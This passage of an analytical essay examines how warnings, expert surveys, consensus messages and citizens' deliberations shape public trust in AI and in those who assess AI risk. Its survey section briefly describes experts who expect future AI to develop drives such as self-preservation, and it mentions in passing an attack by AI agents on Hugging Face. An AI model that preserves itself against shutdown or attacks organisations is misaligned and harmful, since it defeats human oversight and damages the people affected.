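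In an experiment on health chatbots, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured trust and the listener's certainty separately. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* describes how they randomly assigned 500 American adults to different warnings about language models. One group of 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards explaining particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations with a chatbot.

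On a five-point scale, people who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information (2.73 compared with 3.13, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many people said in their reactions that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

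Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. This fits Fernbach and colleagues' finding that people can feel sure without knowing much, but the knowledge test had only two questions. The cards narrowed the gaps in both trust and confidence. However, Zhou and colleagues planned 15 tests of whether the warnings affected some kinds of people differently, so they could expect about one false positive. Only the result for confidence would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

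The experiment did not measure whether people made better decisions about chatbots, so the fall in trust may have been an improvement or an overreaction. The warnings were also about a product that participants could stop using. A person who accepts a warning about extinction has less idea what to do, so she could become more worried without becoming surer about what to support.

### Why AI experts disagree

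For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 completed his survey. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that humans can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

The two camps disagreed less about what to do. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

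The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals. Field concludes that explaining these ideas should come first in communicating about AI safety. But researchers who expect no catastrophe have little reason to read about one, so they may be unfamiliar with these ideas because they aren't worried. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. The survey also asked people to rate their own familiarity rather than testing it, and what people think they know can differ greatly from what they actually know, as it does with GM food. The headline figure is also doubtful, because the paper's summary gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21 per cent, but its detailed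 results imply that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

The best-known figure for expert opinion comes from a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts. Half of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

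This assumption can substantially change the answer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build such a machine, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall estimate is 2 per cent, but she will answer 10 per cent if the question assumes the machine exists. Dietterich's objection is weaker against the finding that many researchers take the risk seriously, because a question about extinction may raise people's estimates but doesn't force them to choose 5 per cent over zero. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned, and that finding this out need not exclude studying other risks.

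Non-response is a bigger problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven replied. The share of those invited who would give 5 per cent or more could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if all the non-respondents would have given less, to 93 per cent, if they would all have given at least that much. The true share is surely well inside these limits, but nobody knows where. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers, a reason unrelated to her views on extinction. The survey also dates from 2023, long before AI agents attacked her company.

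More evidence about current AI might not resolve the experts' disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the current state of the technology and both considered extinction unacceptable, but differed over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

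One host's guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give on a podcast may not be the ones that persuaded them. But the finding fits Field's two clusters, and it suggests that an incident like the July attack will change few expert minds unless it shows whether people can contain a failure. It also gives laypeople a reason not to dismiss the field because its members disagree, since competent people with the same facts can make very different forecasts about something that has never happened.

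### Telling people what experts agree on

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a point, as campaigners often do with human-caused climate change. The theory behind these messages is the gateway belief model, which PsyPost describes as an account of how people use signs of expert agreement to form opinions on complex scientific topics. In this model, the message first raises people's estimate of how many experts agree. That changes their own beliefs, and often how worried or hopeful they feel, and these changes increase their support for a policy.

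The effect of a message about expert agreement shrinks at each step from perceived agreement to belief to support for a law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises people's estimate of expert agreement by 20 points, that each of those points raises belief by 0.3 points, and that each point of belief raises support for a law by 0.3 points. Support would rise by 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8 points. An experiment would need about 12,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly.

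Two experiments, whose plans the researchers registered in advance, have applied the model to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (Science Communication, February 2026) reports that consensus messages raised perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The effect came more through hope when scientists seemed able to work together effectively, and more through beliefs when they did not.

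Such indirect effects can appear even when a message has no clear overall effect on support. The evidence for the later steps is weaker than for the first, because experimenters can randomly assign the message but not the belief that experts agree. People who like AI may assume that scientists like it too.

More importantly, these messages were about AI's potential benefits, so the results don't show that people would come to believe in a danger if they heard that experts agreed on it. A warning would probably evoke worry rather than hope, and some listeners might reject it because they dislike the regulation that could follow.

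An honest consensus message about AI risk is also hard to write. Three obvious candidates all leave out something important:

| Message | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction" | The other half gave a lower figure, most of those invited did not reply, and the question also covered severe disempowerment |
| "Three in four AI experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe" | Only 111 people answered, and 43 per cent thought the risks overstated |
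| "On average, experts put the risk at 10 per cent" | The average depends on how one calculates it |

The last problem is worse than it may seem. The simple average of Yampolskiy's 99 per cent and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent is about 50 per cent. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 24 per cent. If the sceptic had said 0.01 per cent, the simple average would barely change, but the geometric mean method would give 9 per cent.

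A more defensible message would describe both agreement and disagreement: "In surveys, many AI researchers have said that the risk of catastrophe deserves attention. They disagree widely about how likely it is, because they have different expectations about how AI will develop." This is close to what the evidence supports, although "many" is vague because nobody has measured the share well.

Gustafson and Rice's review suggests that the second sentence would make the message less persuasive, but leaving it out could be worse. Listeners can't check whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they can easily find out that LeCun disagrees. If people treat a campaign as they treated the confident witnesses, discovering one well-known dissenter later could damage its credibility more than admitting the disagreement at the start would.

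## How a deliberative procedure is run and measured

A mini-public lets people hear experts disagree in person and ask them why. By 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected 289 examples that public authorities had commissioned since 1986. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* divides them into 12 forms. The first four rows below give averages for four of these forms, with costs from Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*. The OECD counted only face-to-face meetings, so the last row covers an online Deliberative Poll about AI agents, held in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports the poll.

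| Form | People | Meeting time | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days | Recommendations that everyone accepts | No data |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4 days | Recommendations | €67,000 |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 19 days over about 11 months | Detailed report, usually by majority vote | €1.8 million |
| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey answers before and after | No data |
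| Large online dialogue | 503 in the Stanford example | Varies | Survey answers | No data |

An assembly costs about 27 times as much as a jury, but only a little over twice as much per person per day. These figures are rough, because the OECD had costs for only 72 cases. American assemblies can be cheaper. One in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000 over five weekends, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. Involve, a British non-profit that runs such processes, warns that its cost estimates leave out publicity and follow-up.

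The names are also unreliable. Česnulaitytė points out that many recent British "citizens' assemblies" have been closer to juries. A headline about a citizens' assembly on AI could therefore refer to a few days of discussion.

### The question and the draw

The body that commissions a mini-public usually sets its question, and the wording can limit the answers. "How should companies test powerful AI?" presupposes that companies will build it, while "Should companies stop building powerful AI?" makes stopping the main option. Members may accept the slant without noticing it, or notice it and lose trust in the commissioner. One safeguard is to let citizens help set the agenda. In South Australia in 2016, a jury of 50 picked the key issues from an official inquiry into nuclear power, and a jury of 350 later weighed the options.

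Organisers also need to tell members what their answer will be used for. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that people lose trust in a deliberation and its organiser if the deliberation fails to meet unrealistic goals. It cites a Canadian panel on health technologies that had no direct effect on government decisions but showed experts a viewpoint they had not explored. A member who had expected to make policy might have felt cheated.

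Sortition often has two stages. Organisers post perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 invitations, then make a balanced random draw from those who accept. The draw gives each member a varied set of peers to compare judgements with. This could matter a lot, because "people like me" were among the most trusted sources in the 13-country climate survey. A member who finds an AI executive convincing may reconsider if a nurse and a retired engineer at her table are unconvinced.

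But only people who accept the invitation can enter the second draw, so a group could match the population on every census trait and still contain too many people who find AI exciting. Organisers can reduce this problem by also balancing attitudes. Involve's *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* lists attitudes as one of the ways a jury should reflect the population.

### Briefings and witnesses

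Members then learn about the subject from written briefings and witnesses who come to give evidence. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, with 47 members in total, and compared them with nine other projects on energy and the environment. They cite research showing that the information members receive influences their opinions more than any other part of the process.

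A briefing may raise trust in a messenger without anyone noticing. If an official-looking booklet includes the claim that developers test their models thoroughly, readers may believe it without asking who supplied it. For the Stanford forum, academics and non-profit groups checked the materials for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered questions as experts.

Choosing the witnesses is harder. Roberts and colleagues list five ways to do it, from worst to best:

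1. The commissioning body recommends them.
2. An oversight panel, which supervises the process and should include people with different positions, recommends them.
3. Members decide how organisers should find and select them.
4. Members choose from a list of people who have agreed to appear.
5. Members name the people they want to hear.

Organisers rarely have the time or money for the last option. In the wind farm project, an oversight panel named the candidates, and organisers approached 25 people to get seven. One of the seven sat on the oversight panel, because the organisers could find nobody else. All seven were men, although the organisers had invited several women. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022), a later research brief, found no diversity targets for experts and no detailed public account of how organisers had chosen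 the experts or their overseers.

A jury on AI would probably have similar trouble. Few people have worked on the most advanced systems, many of them have a financial interest in the outcome, and some may have signed confidentiality agreements.

Calling witnesses from opposing sides is the most common safeguard against a one-sided selection. It also gives witnesses less reason to exaggerate, since an opponent may speak next. Each wind farm jury heard two witnesses for wind farms, two against and one "neutral" witness who gave the background. A 2007 British summit on climate policy, which the environment ministry intended to use in its work on climate change, heard no opposing case. The government speaker had 20 minutes, while speakers from business, trade unions, academia and a consumer body had five minutes each.

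But a debate between two sides can misrepresent a subject that has more than two. All seven wind farm witnesses disliked the format, most of them for this reason. A panel on AI that heard only from the two extremes, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, might never learn that many researchers hold views in between. The neutral witness does not solve the problem, because jurors in Scotland doubted that theirs was neutral.

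Letting members call witnesses gives organisers less control. The first South Australian jury chose its witnesses from 85 people who had made submissions to the inquiry. For the second, a group of stakeholders suggested 160 candidates and the jurors added 40 more. This safeguard works better after members have learned something, because at the start they may not know what to ask and may pick people who already agree with them. Infrastructure Victoria, which ran two Australian juries in 2016, had its oversight panel choose the first day's witnesses and let jurors choose the rest.

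People also disagree about who counts as an expert (Lightbody and Roberts, 2019, *Experts*). At least half of the wind farm witnesses thought the juries should also have heard from ordinary people who had lived through a local development. Others thought such people were unqualified. For AI, who counts as an expert should depend on the claim, since a translator who has lost work to AI is a better witness on jobs than on loss of control.

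### Small groups and AI moderators

In small groups, members learn how others interpreted the same evidence. A trained moderator tries to make sure everyone speaks. German "planning cells" have no moderators, which saves money but makes it easier for confident people to dominate the discussion.

A moderator can also affect whom members trust, by dwelling on one witness's argument or correcting another's mistake. In the Scottish juries, two organisers sat in as "information officers". They answered questions using only the handbook and the witnesses' evidence, and sometimes challenged the group when everyone agreed too easily. Roberts and colleagues report that this helped jurors understand the subject, but acknowledge that it gave the officers a lot of potential influence.

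AI could do some of this work cheaply for thousands of people at once, and the Stanford forum already used an AI-assisted platform. But people may be less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans.

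| Answer | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expects a good-quality discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Both rows count answers above the midpoint of the scale. Of the 761 people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run version, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

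An AI-moderated panel on AI risk would also tend to lose the people most worried about the subject. AI moderation reduced willingness to take part by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The estimates imply a fall of about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried about AI's risks than average, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. People's attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

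These respondents were imagining an event, so real invitations might produce a larger or smaller gap. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that experiments in which people liked AI's contributions often required or paid them to take part, so those experiments could not measure who would have stayed away.

### Questions to the experts

Members can ask a developer which test result would make the company cancel a release, and then ask the company's critics whether the answer is believable. Everyone in the room can see if the developer avoids the question. A precise answer is some evidence of ability, and admitting an awkward fact is some evidence of integrity.

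In Scotland, witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. How well they answered affected whether jurors thought they were truthful, especially when two witnesses contradicted each other. Several witnesses found this more demanding and adversarial than they had expected. After the first Saturday, witnesses received the remaining questions by email and replied in writing before the jury met again. In South Australia, four witnesses at a time gave short talks and then answered questions together for 45 minutes, which let jurors compare their answers directly.

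In the courtroom experiments, confident witnesses lost credibility once their mistakes came to light. An opponent can point out such mistakes in a mini-public, which could make participants' trust better warranted. James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, argues that people feel freer to think for themselves once they learn that experts disagree. Learning this might also lower their trust in every expert, which would be a mistake if one had a much better case.

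Members can also mistake a good performance for honesty. Witnesses in Scotland worried about the effect of charisma, and one thought it unfair to put small campaign groups up against industry's "slick presentations". The project's researchers observed that jurors mostly asked about facts, but the researchers were judging their own event. Some witnesses made unsupported claims, and none sent their slides in advance, although the organisers had asked them to. In interviews, the witnesses described their own evidence as sound and their opponents' as inaccurate or misleading.

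Public recordings make bad evidence easier to catch, because outside experts can watch and object. This helps most when meetings are weeks apart, as in an assembly. Participants in a Deliberative Poll may have answered their last survey before anyone outside notices an error.

### The vote or report

At the end, an assembly votes on its recommendations and often adds a minority report. Members of a consensus conference present their recommendations to the experts and politicians, who respond immediately. Members can then see more of how the experts behave, since an expert who was charming during questions may be dismissive when citizens reject his advice. A Deliberative Poll ends with a survey, which puts less pressure on members to agree but produces no joint report.

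None of these outputs necessarily measures trust. An assembly that votes for independent inspections of AI companies might do so because it trusts the inspectors or because it distrusts the companies. To find out, organisers have to ask members how much they trust each of them. They should also ask about trust in whoever commissioned the assembly, because members who spend 19 days on a report may trust the government less if it ignores them.

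### Who pays and who organises

People who cannot judge an AI company's safety claims can't easily judge a mini-public's organisers either. Whoever funds the event, writes the question or recruits the witnesses may prefer a particular answer. A company could get a favourable result without lying by choosing a narrow question and unpersuasive opposing witnesses.

The usual safeguard against influence from the commissioner is to have an organisation at arm's length run the lottery and the discussions, as Česnulaitytė recommends. Private firms ran 37 per cent of the cases in the OECD's collection and non-profits ran 29 per cent. But the commissioner still chooses the organiser, and a firm that hopes for more work has some reason to avoid embarrassing its client.

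Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the Stanford forum, a deliberation on how companies should develop AI agents. A university lab led it and outside groups checked the briefing, both of which are safeguards against company influence. Fishkin, who directs the lab, said that the forum was "building trust" as well as better technology. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the forum was meant to test trust or to produce it.

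An oversight panel helps only if its members disagree with each other and have the power to change the procedure. A panel on AI risk could include a developer, a critic who expects catastrophe, a critic who thinks such talk is hype, and someone from a group already affected by AI. If all of them publicly approved the question, the briefing and the witness list, an outsider would have good reason to trust the procedure without having to trust any one member.

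### Measuring a change in trust

Suppose researchers ask people before and after a deliberation whether they trust an organisation that assesses AI systems. They ask a control group the same questions at the same times. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Group | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Control group | 41% | 44% | +3 points |

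The estimated effect is 15 − 3 = 12 points. This assumes that without the event, participants' trust would have risen by three points, as the control group's did. Such a rise could come, for example, from news about AI or from answering the same question twice.

Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. If each group has 226 people, the average size of a Deliberative Poll, and their answers are about as stable as those in the Annenberg survey (a correlation of 0.64), the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true effect could easily be anything from 4 to 20 points. With 34 people in each group, the margin is about 20 points, so the results from a single jury could not show that trust had risen.

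Dropout can make trust appear to rise when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 200 people start, 80 of them (40 per cent) trust the assessor, and 40 of those who distrust it leave early. Trust among the remaining 160 is now 50 per cent. Comparing each person's answers before and after avoids this mistake, but it still leaves out what the 40 would have said at the end. If 88 of the 160 finishers (55 per cent) trust the assessor, counting all 40 dropouts as distrustful puts trust at 44 per cent of the original 200, an effect of 1 point after subtracting the control group's 3-point rise. Counting them all as trusting gives 64 per cent and an effect of 21 points. Researchers can narrow this range by surveying the people who leave.

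Self-selection can bias the comparison even if everyone stays. People who volunteer to discuss AI may follow the news more closely than the control group does. If their trust would have risen by 8 points without the event, the event's real effect was 7 points, not 12. Similar starting levels of 40 and 41 per cent do not rule this out. The best remedy is to recruit more volunteers than there are places, choose at random who attends, and use the rest as the control group. This gives a fair estimate of the event's effect on people who accept such invitations, though it might not hold for people who refuse them.

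Shared discussion groups make the result less certain than the number of participants suggests. If one persuasive member wins over her whole table, the researchers have seen one event and not eleven independent changes of mind. The usual correction multiplies the variance by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the group size and r is how similar the changes within a group are. For groups of 11 and an r of 0.1, the result is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so 226 participants provide as much information as 113 independent people. The estimate stays at 12 points, but its margin of error grows from about 8 to 9.5.

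All the groups at one event also hear the same witnesses. If the assessor sends an unusually likeable speaker, the 12 points may be due to her rather than to deliberation. Adding more groups to the same event would not solve this, so researchers would have to run several events with different speakers. They could also give a third group the briefing without the meetings, to see how much of the effect comes from reading alone.

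A 12-point rise in trust is desirable only if the assessor deserves that trust. To test whether deliberation helps people judge this, researchers could ask participants about two assessors, one of which has been more accurate on claims that others have since checked, and see whether trust in that one rises more.

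## Deliberations about AI and what they changed

Organisers of deliberations about AI have mostly asked participants what they want done with the technology, not whether they trust the people who assess it. The results still show how opinions change when people hear arguments and question experts, and give some evidence on whether the change depends on who organised the event.

### AI in Norwegian public services

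In June and September 2022, Norwegians discussed three decisions the state might make with the help of AI: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release from prison on parole. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this Deliberative Poll. The 118 participants read a briefing and talked in small groups. Each group voted on two questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator put the most popular ones to the panel. A control group of 89 people answered the same surveys without taking part.

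The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The last column subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change:

| Use of AI | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | +0.9 |
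| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | +0.8 |
| Parole | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | +1.0 |

On average, participants went from slightly opposing AI in parole decisions to slightly supporting it. The margins of error are about half a point either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The margins are rough, because they allow neither for the shared discussion groups nor for the same people answering twice.)

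Compared with the control group, participants' ratings of their own knowledge also rose, by about 0.4 points out of 5 for AI and 0.5 for how officials currently make decisions about refugees and sick leave. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that people became more supportive after learning more. But the event raised both support and self-rated knowledge, which doesn't show that one caused the other. A likeable expert could have made people warmer towards AI and also left them feeling well informed. A factual quiz would have been a better measure of knowledge than self-rating, which was misleading among extreme opponents of GM food.

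Fewer than 1 per cent of the 24,001 Norwegians in the original random sample joined the study. Of those who did, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. Reweighting the sample by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the weights did not correct for education.

The Research Council of Norway paid for the project, according to NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* No AI company was involved, so company sponsorship cannot explain why support rose.

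### American polls on AI rules, agents and glasses

James Fishkin and Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab both worked on the Norwegian poll. In October 2025 the lab asked Americans about the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The act is about software that helps make decisions about people, rather than about chatbots. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed AI in work, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build or use it. The summary doesn't report how opinions changed.

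The Colorado sample could detect only large changes. If people's answers were as stable as those in the Annenberg survey, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 15 points, compared with 8 points for the national sample.

The law has since changed so that companies using these systems no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed risk management policy, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). An impact assessment is a kind of safety assessment, so the poll was a good opportunity to ask whether people would trust one that a company had written about its own system.

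The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, in which 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents, dealt more directly with oversight. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They became more open to these riskier uses if agents had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither Meta's summary nor the lab's announcement gives the number of participants who held these views.

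A separate forum that month, which Meta organised with the lab, gives detailed figures. Its subject was AI glasses, a product that Meta sells. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports these results for 319 American participants:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
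| The wearer controls what they process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Governments decide on use in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |
| Companies decide on use in public | 22.7% | 23.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% |
| Workplaces and schools decide on use there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% |

These figures aren't adjusted for changes in the control group. Some of the shift also came from people who started without an opinion. For example, support for letting governments decide rose by 7 points, but the share giving no answer fell by the same amount, and the average score changed so little that chance could easily explain it.

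Participants wanted rules, but most wanted neither governments nor companies to write them. In discussion they doubted governments' motives and competence. They also worried that governments and companies might use footage from the glasses to watch people. This is indirect evidence about trust, because someone can trust a company to build safe glasses without wanting it to decide where people may wear them.

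### What sponsorship can change

According to Meta, the guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not build agents yet would have found these questions hard to answer. The forum on glasses offered five proposals about who should decide on their use in public, and none was a ban.

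A sponsor can affect the choice of participants as well as the questions. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on chatbots with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum* that Meta chose the four countries: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. All four have many Meta users.

The people who check a forum's materials may not be fully independent either. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, helped review the briefing for the Industry-Wide Forum. It also advised the companies' group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. An adviser can still be a strict reviewer, but a sceptical reader would prefer a reviewer with no other role.

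Companies can also choose how to interpret the findings. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the sponsor Cohere, said the results underscored the importance of areas her company already focused on. Meta wrote in its summary that the discussions showed the importance of transparency and education for building public understanding and trust. Education will help if people distrust AI agents because they misunderstand them, but if the distrust comes from agents making expensive mistakes, the agents need to improve.

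Nobody seems to have run the same deliberation on AI with and without a company sponsor, so the size of the sponsor's effect is unknown.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then challenged him with counterarguments in a 35-minute interview, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

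Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from seven bands, so this was a move of only one band, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

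The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 to 28 per cent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

Newcomers changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Newcomers' confidence also rose more, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale against 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that these people had genuinely updated their beliefs. That is probably right, but a persuasive bad argument would also have made people more worried and more confident.

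The event shows that an hour with Soares can change some minds, but it provides little evidence about deliberation. The audience chose to come to a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so a random sample might have reacted quite differently. Soares was also the only main speaker. Kestin put objections to him, but no opposing expert made the case against the book, and the audience did not discuss the arguments in small groups.

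The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in an assembly lasting months, because little else can happen in an hour to change people's views. But people may give a different answer because they have answered the question before, or because they feel they should agree with the speaker. A second audience who heard a critic of the book would have helped show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if most of them were unpersuaded, the average rise would be too high.

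### Dialogues and arguments without a meeting

The Collective Intelligence Project runs online Global Dialogues about every two months. Participants answer questions and can vote on each other's ideas. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. Chatbots ranked above elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders, but below family doctors and public research institutions.

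People evidently judge a product separately from its maker. The index reports no comparison of the same people before and after a dialogue, so it can't show whether taking part changed their trust. It describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe, but the Collective Intelligence Project warns that a later round was not a nationally representative poll. That round had 1,103 people from 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country.

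*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Program for Public Consultation, asked 1,202 American adults whether AI programs that make important decisions, for example about loans or jobs, should have to pass tests before release. The government, or an independent body it approved, would run the tests. After reading five arguments for the proposal and five against, 79 per cent favoured it, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats.

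Many respondents also saw merit in the opposing case. Sixty-two per cent were convinced by the argument that companies would be legally liable if something went wrong, so at least 41 per cent found this argument convincing but still wanted testing. Sixty-four per cent were convinced by the argument that the industry could manage the risks faster than government.

This is strong support for outside testing, but researchers asked people about the proposal only after they had read the arguments, so nobody knows whether the arguments changed their views. The question also combined government and independent testers, so someone who trusts only one of them could have supported the proposal expecting that one to run the tests.

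### Citizens' panels and assemblies

Public bodies and universities have held longer meetings on AI. Belgium organised a citizens' panel for its 2024 presidency of the European Union. Members chosen by lot met over three weekends, and the Belgian Federal Government's report compares their attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel.

Other assemblies have mainly produced recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, which is part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. It also surveyed 734 residents of the region, but they could serve as a control group only if they had answered again after the assembly.

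Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington State, spent about 40 hours in spring 2026 on rules for AI in the county's administration. An assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia recommended a chatbot to help people with questions about care and presented its ideas to the state parliament. Researchers checked whether that assembly met quality standards for mini-publics, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. Taiwan's digital ministry has commissioned "Alignment Assemblies", which gather views on AI from professionals and the public (Participedia describes two such sessions).

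These recommendations do not show whom members trust. Members who want a care chatbot might trust the state to choose a good supplier, a professional to check the answers, or their own experience with ChatGPT.

Britain's recent example was a one-day "stakeholder assembly" rather than a mini-public. Ninety-nine people attended it in Edinburgh in spring 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The resulting report called for a citizens' assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee has made the same recommendation, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

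### Do people just move towards the organisers' view?

A sceptic could say that deliberation on AI moves people towards whatever the organisers already think. Soares's audience became more worried about AI, while participants in Meta's forums became more positive about it. The Stanford lab's report on AI glasses includes the share of people in each forum who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

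| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| AI agents, 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| AI glasses, 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

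The share rose in all ten samples, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if each had been equally likely to rise or fall. Siu said the 2023 result "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion", according to Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the lab. An organiser who expected information to make people like AI would probably say this whether or not the briefing was slanted.

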